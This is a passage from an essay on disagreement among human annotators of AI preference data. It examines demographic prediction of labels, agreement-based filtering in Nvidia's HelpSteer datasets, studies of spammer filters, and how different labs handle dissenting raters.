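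Some of this disagreement may be inconsistency, because each participant rated only five responses, once each. Either way, a model trained on one group's ratings would poorly predict what any particular member wants. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details barely help predict individual labels, which supports this conclusion.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues accept that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement. In earlier work on hate speech, people's social media use and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem predicted their labels much better than gender or education did. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues also describe image annotators in Venezuela whose apparent errors arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations, which data on age and gender would not have revealed.

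Still, they argue that projects should hear from people of different backgrounds even if those people often agree, because their views can diverge on particular topics. This is a good reason to recruit widely, but not to predict a user's taste from their race. Lowmanstone and colleagues used only annotators' past labels, partly because of concerns about predicting behavior from demographic data. Collecting demographic data can also burden the minority groups asked to contribute.

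Demographic details are more useful for checking whether a model or a filter serves one group worse than another. But Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without settling which gaps are unfair.

### Filters that remove dissent

Perspectivists, in turn, object to cleaning preference data with filters that reward agreement with other annotators, because these filters treat a minority view as a sign of poor work.

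Nvidia documented its filtering of the HelpSteer2 dataset unusually well (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed sharply. Nvidia kept only the three scores in closest agreement. Its data supplier removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and Nvidia then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores were still too far apart. In all, filtering excluded about half of the annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, human reviews and the removal of annotators, and to 0.791 after the final cut.

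Nvidia used similar rules for a larger dataset of 40,476 items, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team excluded items with large remaining disagreements, which suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Weighted kappa was 0.89, which the team attributes partly to the filtering.

Agreement measured after keeping only the closest labels is little evidence about the annotators. Suppose five people choose between two responses by flipping coins. At least three of the five labels will always match, so keeping the three in closest agreement produces perfect agreement even though the labels are random. A scale with more points weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

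The filter can also remove the best-informed label. HelpSteer3's scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Suppose the rice annotators who chose B gave 2, 2 and 1, the one who caught the wrong figure gave −3, and the one who likes short answers gave −2. The filter keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, which include the misclick and the oversight. It deletes both labels for A and records B as better.

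Nvidia defends its data by pointing to results. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's 10,000 or so pairs led the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024 with 92.0%, and models trained on HelpSteer3 later led two harder tests. But these tests measure how often a model picks the designated winner of each pair, so they can't show whether it has lost minority preferences. The annotators also worked from detailed guidelines, so some of the labels that the filters removed were probably errors by the project's own standard, though the published figures don't show how many.

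Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured what annotator filters remove, using two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 people, including 40 spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their experience of online piecework. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by three common reliability scores, including average agreement with other annotators, and removed the lowest-ranked.

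On the survey, removing nobody classified about 81% of people correctly, because most were honest, and no method did better. On the safety data, two of the three methods did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed few people, and they did best at 2–4%. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average ratings away from those of the honest annotators. The researchers therefore advise removing fewer than 5%.

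The methods failed partly because real spammers don't behave as the filters assume. Most couldn't be told apart from honest annotators by their labels. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer more than honest annotators did. When the researchers simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, agreement scores didn't catch them. The equivalent in preference data would be someone who always picks the longer response without reading it. If most people prefer longer responses, that person will pass an agreement check, while a careful annotator who likes short ones may not. However, neither dataset contains preference pairs, and the earlier researchers may have misidentified some spammers.

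Even a filter prompted by real misconduct can end up flagging people for disagreement. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, found by inspection that several prolific annotators were not reading the posts. It then flagged as "malicious" anyone who matched the majority of the other seven annotators less than 25% of the time. If the only options were the three categories the paper mentions (for Brexit, against it, and neither), someone clicking at random would match the majority about a third of the time and would usually pass. The rule would mostly catch people who disagreed with the majority more often than chance.

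Whether it makes sense to remove dissenting annotators depends on their role in the project. OpenAI said InstructGPT was aligned to its researchers' preferences, so Coyne finds it consistent that the company tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne calls it self-defeat when a project claims to represent the public but removes people for disagreeing, because one part of the process undermines the other.

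Critics and defenders of perspectivism now disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of preferences as well as misunderstandings. Chua and colleagues, arguing from the other side, say that an unpopular response isn't always valid and that vote counts alone can't show whether it is. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises projects to find out why annotators disagree before filtering on agreement, and ideally to inspect the flagged items by hand. Both camps would accept checks that don't depend on popularity, such as control items and time spent on the task.

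The two sides still disagree over contested items that nobody has investigated, which Nvidia's rules drop and perspectivists would keep. There is little evidence on which policy does less damage, because projects rarely save the labels they reject. Of the 22 datasets that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered, only two were still available and included both several people's answers to each question and the answers of known spammers.
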